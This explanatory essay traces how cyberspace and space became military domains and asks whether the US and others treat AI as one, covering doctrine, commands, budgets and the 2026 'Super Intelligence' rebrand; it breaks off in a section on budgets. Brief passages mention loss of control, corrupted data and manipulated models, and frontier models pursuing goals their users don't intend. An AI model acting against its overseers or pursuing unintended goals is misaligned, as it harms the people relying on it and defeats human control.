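# How treating AI as a military domain shapes the way institutions handle AI risk

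## What a military domain is, and how cyberspace and space became domains

In military usage, a domain is a setting such as land, sea or air in which armed forces plan and conduct operations, and for which they organise, train and equip. The United States and NATO now recognise five: land, maritime, air and the two newest, space and cyberspace. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) adopted both of these before NATO, which added cyberspace in 2016 and space in 2019.

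A government can also treat a technology as a place where states fight and seek superiority without formally listing it as a military domain. This is domain framing. It matters for artificial intelligence because armed forces want much the same systems that companies sell to the public and that safety researchers worry about, and an institution organised to win a contest may notice some dangers sooner than others.

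The dangers of AI fall into three broad kinds. Misuse is harm that somebody uses AI to cause intentionally, as when a criminal uses a model to write malicious code or a group uses one to plan a biological attack. Malfunction is harm that nobody intends, caused by a system going wrong. It ranges from bad medical advice to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. It also includes harm from poor alignment, since alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Systemic harm, such as lost jobs or heavy dependence on a few suppliers, comes from the wide use of AI across society and can arise even when every system works as designed. The International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio whose first full edition appeared in January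 2025, uses much the same division. The kinds overlap, since a model with faulty safeguards is also easier to misuse. But only misuse always involves an adversary, which is the kind of threat military planners know best.

### A word without a settled definition

"Domain" entered US military language late and without much discussion. In The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*, US Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer traces the term to *Joint Vision 2020*, the Pentagon's 2000 statement of long-range aims. Earlier documents had used "dimensions". Erik Heftye, a retired Air Force officer, dates the term to the 1990s, according to The Dupuy Institute's *On Domains And Doctrine* (2017). Both agree that its meaning stayed vague. Heftye argued in The Strategy Bridge's *Multi-Domain Confusion* that the term had nonetheless become powerful, because it sets the most basic boundaries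 between parts of the armed forces.

Others found no official definition of "domain." Crowther (2017), in *National Defense and the Cyber Domain*, noted that the Pentagon defined cyberspace as a kind of domain but left "domain" itself undefined. Donnelly and Farley (2019), in *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, found the same gap in Joint Publication 3-0, the main US manual on joint operations. The Pentagon's dictionary did define each of the five domains, and Kreuzer compared those entries. Land ends at the high-water mark. Air extends upward until the atmosphere no longer makes a practical difference to operations, and space begins there. Cyberspace consists of networks, computers and the data they hold. The other four domains are regions that stay fixed as the technology inside them changes, but cyberspace is made of the technology itself, so its boundaries change with every new device.

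In 2005 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, made an early attempt at a general definition. Their concept paper, which a later edition superseded, defined a domain as any "space" through which a force could influence its target, including physical domains, virtual ones (information and cyber) and human ones (cognitive, moral and social). The US Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), defines a domain much more narrowly, as a "physically defined portion of an operational environment" that demands its own fighting skills. It ties most domains to the service that trains people in those skills. Cyberspace fits this definition poorly. The manual describes only the other four domains by their physical characteristics, and calls cyberspace a man-made network of networks that runs through them all.

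Scholars have offered stricter tests. Donnelly and Farley favoured a definition by Jeffrey Reilly, for whom a domain is a "critical macro manoeuvre space" that a force must enter or control in order to act freely and gain the superiority its mission requires. "Macro" is there to stop the list from growing without end. Otherwise flying at 1,000 feet and flying at 50,000 feet could count as separate domains. The requirement of access explains why space was not a domain in this sense before Sputnik in 1957, although it plainly existed. Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert proposed six criteria, which the essay *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* sets out:

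- operating there takes unique capabilities;
- no other domain fully contains it;
- friendly and opposing forces can both be present;
- one side can exert control over it;
- it offers synergy with other domains;
- it allows a force to act from one domain against an opponent's weakness in another.

In July 2022, NATO agreed on its own definition of an operational domain: a "specified sphere of capabilities and activities" that forces can apply in the area where they plan and act. An accompanying note lists the five domains. The same essay points out that this definition is a political consensus, which every ally had to approve, and that it gives no theoretical basis for deciding what else might qualify. The definition could apply to almost any military specialism, so in practice the list determines what counts as a domain.

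The looseness has consequences, because calling something a domain suggests, before anyone has argued for it, that one side can and should dominate it. In law, a domain is land that someone owns or territory that someone rules. Kreuzer thinks this sense lay behind *Joint Vision 2020*, whose central message was "full spectrum dominance". Yet outside land, he notes, military control has always been temporary. A navy can move freely for a while and keep its opponent from doing the same, but it does not own the ocean.

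### What normally follows from the label

Most accounts of military domains start with doctrine. Joint doctrine sets the principles and agreed terms under which the US services fight together in each domain, as Breaking Defense's *New joint force space doctrine clarifies Space Command's offensive, defensive ops* (2023) explains. The first joint manual for space appeared in 2002. Every edition was public until 2023, when the Joint Staff limited the new one to the Defense Department, although it was unclassified.

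Each US service trains its leaders to be expert in a primary domain, and a new domain creates pressure for specialists with their own schools and career paths. It also raises the question of who is in charge. In the US, a service recruits, trains and equips forces, while a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region or a function, directs operations. Cyberspace and space have each led to new institutions, including US Cyber Command, which is a combatant command, and the US Space Force, which is a service.

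French doctrine makes the link between domains and command explicit. It distinguishes *milieux*, which correspond to the five domains, from two *champs*, or fields, which are information and the electromagnetic spectrum. Forces confront each other in these fields, but the fields have no command structure of their own, so having a commander is part of what separates a domain from a field.

Crowther describes the domain label as a message to Pentagon leaders that they must take cyber issues as seriously as those of air, sea, land and space. Kreuzer argues that the United States made cyber a domain so that it would get priority in budgets and procurement, because domains have historically ranked highest among the Pentagon's categories. A domain also gives a force a lasting reason to exist. In 1954, when the US Navy had run out of rivals at sea, the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked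 what it did that obliged society to pay for it. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, began his introduction to Schneider, Goldman and Warner's *Ten Years In* (2020) with Huntington's question. He asked the same of his own command and answered that its job was to contest adversaries in cyberspace continuously, without waiting for a major attack.

NATO has less to reorganise, because its members own most of the forces. Even so, the Dutch research institute HCSS (2017) concluded that the alliance's cyber planning did not yet reflect the full scope of a domain. HCSS recommended that NATO emphasise deterrence, treat cyber as including operational capabilities in their own right, and define the roles of its commands and member states more clearly.

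### Cyberspace

The Pentagon worried about computer networks long before it called them a domain. Michael Warner's history in *Ten Years In* dates official recognition of the danger to 1984, when President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that treated it mainly as foreign spying on government and private data. In 1992 Donald Atwood, the deputy defense secretary, issued secret guidance on "information warfare" that covered both attack and defence. Officials renamed the field "information operations" in 1996, because the United States already had a commanding military lead and the Clinton administration saw no reason to advertise another advantage. The forces involved were still small in the early 2000s, when a joint task force for computer network operations had a $26 million budget and 122 posts, about as many as an infantry company.

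The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy* (2004) listed cyberspace as a domain, stating that the armed forces had to be able to operate across the "air, land, sea, space and cyberspace domains of the battlespace". The chiefs included it because US forces had come to depend on networks and data, and because anyone with an internet connection could now obtain the tools to attack them. The usage was not yet settled. Elsewhere in the document, the chiefs grouped cyberspace with international waters and airspace as part of the "global commons", a phrase that suggests a shared resource more than a battlefield.

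The Air Force took up the idea most energetically. On 7 December 2005 its civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, published a new mission statement that committed it to fly and fight in air, space and cyberspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in the Third Domain* (2007) gives the reasoning of Lani Kass, who directed the Air Force's cyberspace task force. She argued that enemies were operating online without constraint while American forces grew more dependent on the same systems. In a speech, the U.S. Air Force's *Cyberspace as a Domain In which the Air Force Flies and Fights*, Wynne said that cyberspace was itself a domain, whereas communications, intelligence and surveillance were functions that forces carried out in every domain.

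Kass's version of cyberspace covered the entire electromagnetic spectrum, so jamming a mobile phone to stop a roadside bomb counted as a cyber operation, and so did taking infrared pictures from a satellite. Butler (2013), in *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought*, attributes this breadth to advocates' need to overcome conservative resistance and win attention and resources for cyberspace. Sceptics could object that no other domain consisted of the equipment used in it. Including the spectrum gave advocates an answer, because it was physical and already familiar to officers who had practised electronic warfare. Daniel Kuehl of the National Defense University, who had long argued for linking cyberspace to the spectrum, played a major part in drafting the Pentagon's 2006 definition.

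The definition soon caused problems. When more than 65 Air Force specialists met in September 2007 to plan cyber training, they asked why radar jammers and computer network operators were entering the same career field, and whether an airborne laser counted as a cyber weapon. Butler adds that the definition included radar but excluded sonar, which does a similar job with sound. In 2008 the Pentagon replaced it with a definition based on information technology and networks. By then cyberspace was established as a domain, and it remained one even after the argument that had helped establish it was abandoned. Butler, an Air Force officer, accepts that cyberspace is a domain, so his account of how the case was made is not an opponent's.

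The 2006 definition comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations*, a secret document that the government later declassified. In March 2006, Pentagon planning guidance called for a plan for "securing cyberspace". General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw an urgent need for a broader plan and had the drafters cover all cyberspace operations. The resulting strategy combined defence, intelligence gathering and attack, and its stated goal was US military superiority. Joint doctrine at the time did not list cyberspace as a domain, and the official dictionary called it a "notional environment". The drafters justified the change by saying that treating cyberspace as a domain would help planners work out its place in military operations.

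They also noted that in cyberspace, unlike the physical domains, "a risk accepted by one is a risk assumed by all". A weakness that one user tolerates in a shared network exposes everyone else on it. This is hard to reconcile with the goal of superiority, which assumes that one side can be strong while the other is weak.

The argument became more urgent in 2008, when someone inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Malicious code spread through classified and unclassified systems of Central Command, the headquarters for that region. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the incident two years later in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had placed the code on the drive, and that it was the most significant breach of US military computers ever. Inside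 Defense, a trade publication, reported soon afterwards that some analysts had begun to doubt that foreign spies were responsible, but this did little to slow the policy. Lynn described the Pentagon's effort to remove the code, Operation Buckshot Yankee, as the turning point in its cyber defence.

People now remember the article for its announcement that the Pentagon had "formally recognized cyberspace as a new domain of warfare". Lynn argued that cyberspace, although man-made, had become as critical to military operations as land, sea, air and space, so the armed forces had to be able to defend it and operate within it. He concluded that these operations needed a suitable organisational structure, and the new Cyber Command would replace a loose set of task forces. Lynn wanted authority and resources in one place, and he wanted military expertise to help protect civilian infrastructure on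 which the armed forces relied.

Some of the article's ideas did not follow from treating cyberspace as a battlefield. Lynn argued that the threat of retaliation would work poorly, because victims often could not tell who had attacked them, and that it was better to keep attackers from benefiting through good defence. In a single bracketed sentence, he also suggested that international norms for cyberspace might have to follow the model of public health or law enforcement. Those models are quite different ways to think about a shared network, and they would have suggested other lead agencies.

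The Pentagon's first formal cyber strategy followed in July 2011. Under it, the department would treat cyberspace "as an operational domain" and organise, train and equip forces for it, according to the public radio station WYSO's *Pentagon Strategy Prepares For War In Cyberspace* (2011). Lynn said the United States reserved the right to answer serious cyberattacks with proportionate military force under the laws of armed conflict. He also stressed that the strategy was chiefly defensive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Issues Cyber Strategy*. In Foreign Affairs' *The Pentagon's Cyberstrategy, One Year Later*, Lynn recalled having announced in 2010 that cyberspace was an "operational domain", but he had actually written "domain of warfare". The milder phrase suited a defensive message, though the organisational consequences were the same.

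NATO adopted the idea five years later. Its defence ministers agreed in June 2016 to treat cyberspace as an operational domain, and allied leaders confirmed the decision at their Warsaw summit in July. Most conflicts already had a digital side, and the leaders wanted the alliance to defend itself in cyberspace as effectively as on land, at sea and in the air. The United States had been pushing in this direction for some time. In 2010 Lynn had called on the US government to make sure that NATO moved more resources into cyber defence. After the summit, NATO revised *AJP-3*, its doctrine for conducting operations, to add an annex that establishes cyber as a separate domain.

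### Space

Space was easier than cyberspace to regard as a domain because it was clearly a physical place. When the Air Force created its Space Command in 1982, the first commander, General James Hartinger, called space "a theater of operations" and said it had been only a matter of time before the service treated it as one. In 2000, *Joint Vision 2020* listed space with land, sea and air as a matter of course. Over the next two decades, officials became more willing to say publicly that they expected to fight there.

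In January 2001, a commission created by Congress argued that space would see conflict, just as air, land and sea had. Donald Rumsfeld chaired the commission until he was nominated as defense secretary, and it worked amid complaints that the Air Force, run largely by pilots, neglected satellites in favour of aircraft. The United States depended on satellites more than any other country, which made them an attractive target, and the commission warned of a "Space Pearl Harbor". It asked the president to make space a national security priority and left open the possibility of a separate military department for space.

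Six years later, on 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own ageing weather satellites with a missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The test proved that China could attack a satellite in low orbit, which was evidence the commission had lacked. The debris also endangered every satellite at a similar height, including China's own, so governments could see the test either as a military threat or as pollution of a shared environment. For some years US policy reflected both views. In 2012 the Obama administration agreed to work with the European Union and others on an international code of conduct for space, but the effort stalled in 2015.

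The military view of space became more common as China and Russia continued to develop anti-satellite weapons. Air Force commanders increasingly described space as a "warfighting domain", partly to change the habits of units that had long seen their job as providing services, such as navigation or weather data, to troops elsewhere. Members of Congress who wanted a separate space service also found the phrase useful. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy applied it to both space and cyberspace, and in March of that year President Donald Trump said that space was a warfighting domain just like land, air and sea. The Space Force followed in December 2019.

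NATO's foreign ministers recognised space as an operational domain in November 2019, and its leaders endorsed the decision in London the following month. Jens Stoltenberg, then the secretary general, said that the alliance had no intention of putting weapons in space. The benefit he described was administrative, since NATO planners would now be able to ask allies for services such as satellite communications and imagery. Doctrine took longer to change. When NATO revised *AJP-3.3*, its manual on air operations, the manual still covered space in a chapter, and a separate publication was in development.

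Kreuzer rejects cyberspace as a domain but accepts space. Orbital mechanics, the cost and limits of launch, and an environment that kills unprotected humans all require equipment and methods that aircraft crews do not need. Space easily meets the physical criteria used by critics of calling cyberspace a domain.

### The spectrum and the "human domain"

In the mid-2010s, Pentagon leaders considered making the electromagnetic spectrum a domain but decided against it. The spectrum is the range of radio waves, light and other radiation that radios, radar and many sensors depend on. It looked like the obvious next domain because nearly every modern unit uses it and opponents fight over it by jamming. Kreuzer quotes the leaders' stated reason for rejecting the idea, which was that the spectrum is "inseparable from the domains established in joint doctrine". Donnelly and Farley found a similar view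 in a joint manual on communications, which described the spectrum as cutting across all the physical domains.

Kreuzer's reply is hard to answer, because cyberspace is also inseparable from the other domains now that ships, aircraft, satellites and foot soldiers all carry networked computers. The objection to the spectrum should therefore apply to cyberspace too. The Pentagon probably treated the two differently for historical reasons. Cyberspace already had a command, a budget and a place in strategy by the time the Pentagon considered the spectrum, and electronic warfare specialists, the spectrum's oldest users, already belonged to the existing services.

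In the early 2010s, the "human domain" had supporters in the Army and among special operations forces. After long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, they argued that success depended on understanding and influencing populations, and that the services had no proper place for this work. Heftye wanted to revive the 2005 concept paper's division of domains into physical, virtual and human. The Army eventually adopted a different scheme in *FM 3-0*, which treats the human, the physical and the informational as "dimensions" that run through all five domains. Richard Creed, a senior Army doctrine official, told Breaking Defense that soldiers had left information to technicians when doctrine set it apart as its own environment, and that treating it as a dimension of every domain made it every commander's responsibility.

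A more theoretical objection concerns the "cognitive domain", which is closely related to the human domain. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* argues that dividing war into domains simplifies planning only if most of what matters in a domain happens inside it. Efforts to shape what people think depend so heavily on events on land, at sea, in the air and online that, in the essay's view, a separate domain for them would make planning harder. It also argues that planners have to act on physical things even when they aim to break an enemy's will. It illustrates this with Clausewitz's comparison of war to a wrestling match, since a wrestler in a chokehold loses consciousness however determined he is.

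Militaries that work closely together and face many of the same threats recognise different domains. Spain and Poland recognise a cognitive domain. Switzerland counts seven domains, including the electromagnetic spectrum and information as separate entries, while the United Kingdom has widened its cyber domain to include the spectrum. NATO's capstone doctrine, *AJP-01*, keeps to five domains and mentions the electromagnetic and acoustic spectra alongside them. There is no agreed test for whether a new candidate, such as AI, qualifies as a domain. The outcome depends a good deal on who wants the label and what they hope to gain from it.

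### "AI in the military domain"

When diplomats discuss AI in "the military domain", they mean its use in military affairs, as opposed to civilian life. They are not describing AI as a domain in its own right. The Netherlands and South Korea launched a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which first met in The Hague in February 2023. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "artificial intelligence in the military domain". Both the summits and the resolution concern how armed forces use AI, for example to select targets, sort intelligence or manage supplies, and what rules and human judgement should govern those uses.

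A state that treats AI itself as a domain sees the models, the chips that run them and the people who build them as things it must hold, protect and deny to its rivals, whether or not a soldier ever uses them. An army that buys software to schedule truck repairs is using AI in the military domain, whereas a government that restricts a civilian chatbot company's exports to stay ahead of a rival is closer to treating AI as a domain. A state can do both, and it can sign a declaration on responsible military use while regarding AI as a field in which it must have superiority.

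## How far AI is treated as a domain

By December 2026, no state or alliance had publicly declared AI a military domain. US joint doctrine still has the same five domains that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) listed in a guide for planners. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of the joint manuals as of May 2025, lists volumes on subjects as narrow as bulk petroleum and military deception, but none on AI. Even a manual would not make AI a domain, since the electromagnetic spectrum has one and the Pentagon refused to make it a domain.

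The American defence documents of 2026 did not add AI to the list of military domains. Presenting the Pentagon's new AI strategy in January, defence secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains", as The News reported. In that phrase, AI is something forces use in the existing domains. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* uses "domain" to mean little more than a field of activity when it refers to American leadership "within the domain of artificial intelligence".

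NATO also keeps to five domains. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, is about using the technology responsibly, and Britain's Defence AI Strategy of 2022 treats AI as something for the whole force to adopt. China's government has not publicly declared AI a domain either. The usual Chinese word for "domain", *lingyu*, also means "field", so a Chinese author can write about the AI *lingyu* without claiming that it is a place where armies fight.

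### AI as an enabler

Officials usually describe AI as an enabler, a technology that improves what forces already do in every domain. For example, the Pentagon's first AI strategy, written in 2018, proposed using AI to improve commanders' understanding of a situation, make equipment safer to operate, predict when parts would fail and simplify paperwork.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created that year, had similar priorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), it coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its early missions were much like those a civilian organisation might choose, and included maintenance, disaster relief, the health of service members and business processes.

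In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, compared AI to electricity. It also warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI, and it urged the Pentagon to be ready to use the technology widely by 2025. These messages are consistent, because a government can hold the enabler view and still engage in domain framing. Oil, for example, is an enabler that no army lists as a domain, yet states have fought to hold it and to keep it from their enemies.

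The enabler view has persisted through a change of president. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the Biden administration as keen to lead internationally and more interested in regulating AI than in integrating it into the armed forces. The Trump administration has been more isolationist. Competition with China is part of both approaches. Before it was renamed in November 2026, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) still described its chief's job on its *Leadership* page as speeding the adoption of data and AI to "generate decision advantage".

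Under the enabler view, no single organization is responsible for AI in the way that a navy is responsible for war at sea. Every service buys and uses AI, and a central office tries to help them.

### Decision-space and "intelligentized" war

Elise Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) that military competition increasingly concerns control over "decision-space". In her account, AI in a headquarters filters information, orders options and shortens the time before a commander commits to one. A force that does this faster can leave its opponent with fewer and more predictable choices. Annett therefore calls decision-space a "battle domain" that each side can shape, contest and degrade.

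Her first recommendation is that the Pentagon formally recognise AI as a warfighting domain, which confirms that it had not done so by February 2026. She argues that recognition would focus doctrine and planning on the quality of decisions and the control of escalation rather than the performance of individual weapons. She also wants legal and ethical limits built into the software and the chain of command, because she thinks they work better there than in occasional outside reviews. This might catch problems earlier, but it would also give more responsibility for the limits to the institution that most wants speed.

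Decision-space has the same weakness as the cognitive domain, because most of what matters in it happens in other domains. A commander's decisions are about ships, aircraft, troops and networks. Even if the Pentagon accepted the proposal, the new domain would be decisions rather than AI, and an enemy could contest it without using AI, for example by deploying an inflatable decoy tank or cutting a cable.

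Three weeks earlier, Annett had used more conventional language in a paper with Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), which called AI an "enabling element of state capacity". They also argued that AI systems shape command by determining which data and options reach a commander, so the idea of AI as an enabler is closer to the idea of AI as a domain than the terms suggest. An enabler that every commander relies on becomes an obvious target, and Annett and Giordano list corrupted data and manipulated models among the new weaknesses.

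China's version is "intelligentized" warfare, an awkward translation of *zhinenghua*. Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation as a sequence in which armies first mechanised, then "informationized" by connecting their forces through networks, and are now beginning to build AI into everything they do. Xi Jinping called for faster progress towards military intelligentization in 2017, and China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. The concept describes a stage in the development of the whole force, so it resembles the American view of AI as an enabler. Annett and Giordano describe intelligentization as the use of AI within and across operational domains, and argue that it puts pressure on US forces to adopt AI faster.

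Some Chinese military writers go further and urge the armed forces to win "command of intelligence", a phrase modelled on "command of the air" and "command of the sea". This clearly frames AI as a domain, although it doesn't add AI to any official list of domains.

Scale AI, an American company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, promotes "agentic warfare", in which software agents do much of the planning and coordination. The Washington Times (2026) described this as a new form of combat. In *Agentic Warfare*, the company called for changes to doctrine, command relationships, staff structures, training, force design and procurement. These are nearly all the changes that normally follow when a military recognises a domain. The company has an obvious commercial interest in them, but its complaint that joint doctrine on AI remains thin matches the public record.

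### From artificial to "super" intelligence

The most visible change of 2026 was the US government's new name for AI. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents.

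Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order uses "super intelligence" (SI) far more broadly. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI covers whatever federal law already defined as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments in pursuit of objectives set by humans, so it covers a program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes.

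Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts found the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The term may also make safety policy harder to discuss. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence. In the ordinary sense of the word, the ban would stop a kind of system that many researchers fear nobody could control, but under the federal definition it would cover the truck program.

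The White House said publicly that it changed the term because "artificial" understated what the systems can do. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Trump and his staff also suggested the new term would commit the government to accelerating the technology against America's adversaries. Politico saw an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development, according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump called people who kept using the old term "the enemy". Whatever their motives, officials were presenting the new term as part of a contest between states.

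The order did not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. It also told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a legal definition of SI within 60 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter more than the new name, but only Congress can enact it. Wiley expects it to affect laws on AI research, computer chips and technical standards. Usage has been uneven. California ordered its own agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms on the websites of several federal departments.

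The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) carried the announcement. The office received a new logo, web address and social media accounts, and its redesigned website gave fewer details of its staff. The Pentagon announced no new powers, money or place in the chain of command for the office. Its tenders, partnerships and programmes were to continue without interruption, including the Maven Smart System, software that the armed forces use to combine intelligence and direct operations. Four civilian departments, including the Treasury and Homeland Security, gave their chief AI officers new titles, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

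The language did become more ambitious. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain", which is a bigger claim than "decision advantage". But Hegseth had already promised "America's military AI dominance" in January, so the renaming reflected an aim the Pentagon already had.

A new task force may prove more significant. Giella reports that the administration has set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead work on a mostly civilian technology would fit with treating AI as a military domain. But the guidance she mentions concerns compliance, which is an ordinary regulatory matter.

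### Five markers

A formal declaration is a poor test on its own of whether AI is treated as a domain, because cyberspace gained much of what a military domain normally has while its status was still unclear. This section instead uses five markers to compare AI with cyberspace in 2009, when the Pentagon was only beginning to build a command for it, and in 2018, when that command became a full combatant command.

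| Marker | Cyberspace, 2009 | Cyberspace, 2018 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a domain in doctrine | Yes, in the official definition | Yes, though usage still varied | No |
| Own budget line | No agreed total | Yes | Partly |
| Own command | Ordered, but below full rank | Yes | No |
| Classified authorities | Yes | Yes, and easier to use | Partly |
| Declared aim of superiority | Yes, in a secret strategy | Yes, in public | Yes, in public |

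**Doctrine.** In 2008 the Pentagon defined cyberspace as "a global domain within the information environment". Its dictionary had entries for the "land domain" and the "air domain", but for cyberspace the word "domain" appeared only inside the definition, as Kreuzer pointed out in The Strategy Bridge. The ambiguity remained in 2018, when the National Defense Strategy called cyberspace a warfighting domain but a Joint Chiefs paper on strategy listed only land, maritime, air and space. The paper placed cyberspace in the "information environment" that all four share, as The Strategist noticed. The paper was not authoritative, but it shows that cyberspace could be treated as a domain without a consistent definition. AI has even less recognition as a domain in doctrine than cyberspace had then.

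**Budget.** In 2011, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no agreed method for adding up what it spent on cyberspace. By 2018, the Pentagon was presenting a total with its annual budget request. AI is somewhere between these two stages. The central AI office has its own budget, but much AI spending is inside programmes for weapons, intelligence and administration.

The Pentagon has a combatant command for cyber but not for AI. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command as part of Strategic Command in June 2009, and it became a full combatant command in May 2018. The AI office began in 2018 as a centre under the Pentagon's chief information officer. From 2022 its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the undersecretary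 for research and engineering, which the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the original centre, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. The office itself said the change would speed up adoption (CDAO 2025). It now belongs to what the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* calls an "ecosystem" of research and innovation bodies, none of which directs operations.

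Cyber operations have their own classified authorities, but the evidence for AI is mixed. By 2009, President George W. Bush had signed secret directives on network attack and on national cybersecurity. In 2018 Trump signed another, which let the defense secretary approve some cyber operations without the lengthy review that the Obama administration had required. For AI, a 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test to decide which frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability) the government should treat as "covered" because of their cyber abilities. These measures keep some policy and testing secret, but there is no public sign of a separate authority for operations against a rival's AI. Such an attack would presumably come under the existing cyber rules.

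**Superiority.** The Pentagon's 2006 cyber strategy made superiority its goal, but the document was secret. In 2018 Cyber Command put "cyberspace superiority" in the title of its published vision. For AI, officials announced the goal before most of the institutions existed, and they describe it in two ways. In Stanley's phrase "superiority across every domain", AI is a means of winning elsewhere. Only Hegseth's "AI dominance", in which AI itself is the thing to win, clearly frames AI as a domain.

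On these measures, military AI in 2026 is less like a domain than cyberspace was in 2009, and the largest gaps are in doctrine and command. This comparison is tentative, partly because the measures come from cyberspace and mostly reflect how the Pentagon organises itself. Companies build the most capable AI, and a government can treat it as something to hold and deny to others by restricting exports or access to models, without creating any military posts.

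### Does "AI" cover too much?

A different objection is that nobody should treat AI as one thing at all. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that researchers and policymakers should avoid the term as far as possible and name the systems they mean. Using armed forces as their example, they sort military AI by the work it does:

- decision support, which includes processing intelligence and recommending targets;
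- weapons, from munitions that steer themselves over the last stretch to swarms;
- support for operations, including logistics and the development of tactics;
- office work and other routine administration.

Military AI systems go wrong in different ways. Wood and colleagues give the example of facial recognition from Clearview AI, which raises questions about its reliability and about whether the company broke the law by collecting images from the internet to build its database. With a tool that recommends targets, officers under pressure may trust the suggestions too readily. Neither criticism applies to software that forecasts demand for spare parts. Wood and colleagues conclude that no one should try to regulate "AI" as such. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity", rather than a discrete one like the railway.

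The "super intelligence" order is a good example of what worries Wood and colleagues, since it replaced one umbrella term with another that is equally broad. Their definition requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour, but the broader federal definition requires neither. A decision-support program with hand-written rules, of the kind armies have used since the 1970s, could arguably count as Super Intelligence.

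Variety alone is not enough to rule out a domain. Submarines, minesweepers and hospital ships have little in common except the sea, but the sea gives them shared problems, such as weather and distance from port. Spare-parts software and a self-steering munition have no such shared medium, so the variety of AI uses does count against a formal AI domain with one doctrine and one commander.

The argument for examining each use of AI separately is weaker for frontier models. A single model can summarise intelligence, write code, find software flaws and draft orders, so it falls into several of the categories that Wood and colleagues set out. Annett and Giordano mention the Pentagon's plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. If one of those models is easy to manipulate, or pursues goals its users don't intend, the same defect can appear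 in the intelligence cell, the supply office and the headquarters at once. For that kind of risk, the model is the right thing to examine, and a list of separate uses could hide the defect they share.

States also compete for inputs that many of these systems share, especially advanced chips, large data centres and the people who can build frontier models. A rival that loses access to them falls behind in many applications at once. Domain framing therefore makes most sense for frontier models and their inputs, which are also the main concern of researchers who worry about loss of control. It makes little sense for the truck program, even though the federal government now uses the same name for both.

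## What the framing does to budgets

In the United States, a military domain receives money in steps. Political leaders or senior officers first give an organisation a mission, such as defending military networks. Planners then work out what people, equipment and training the mission needs, which the Pentagon calls requirements. Budget staff price each requirement and enter it as a line in the annual request to Congress. Someone then has to defend that line every year against other uses of the money. A command or service dedicated to the domain has more reason to do this than an office with many other duties.

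Cyber Command went through all of these steps. In 2012 the Pentagon planned a Cyber Mission Force of 133 teams to carry out the command's operations, according to DefenseScoop's *US Cyber Command releases first full budget* (2023). The training, sensors and software the teams needed became budget lines in a programme called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. In 2017 Admiral Michael Rogers, who led the command, asked Congress for $647 million for fiscal 2018. The command's own promotion to a full combatant command was one of the three needs he gave for the money, along with building up the teams and fighting the Islamic State online, according to FCW's *CyberCom seeks 16 percent budget surge for 2018* (2017).

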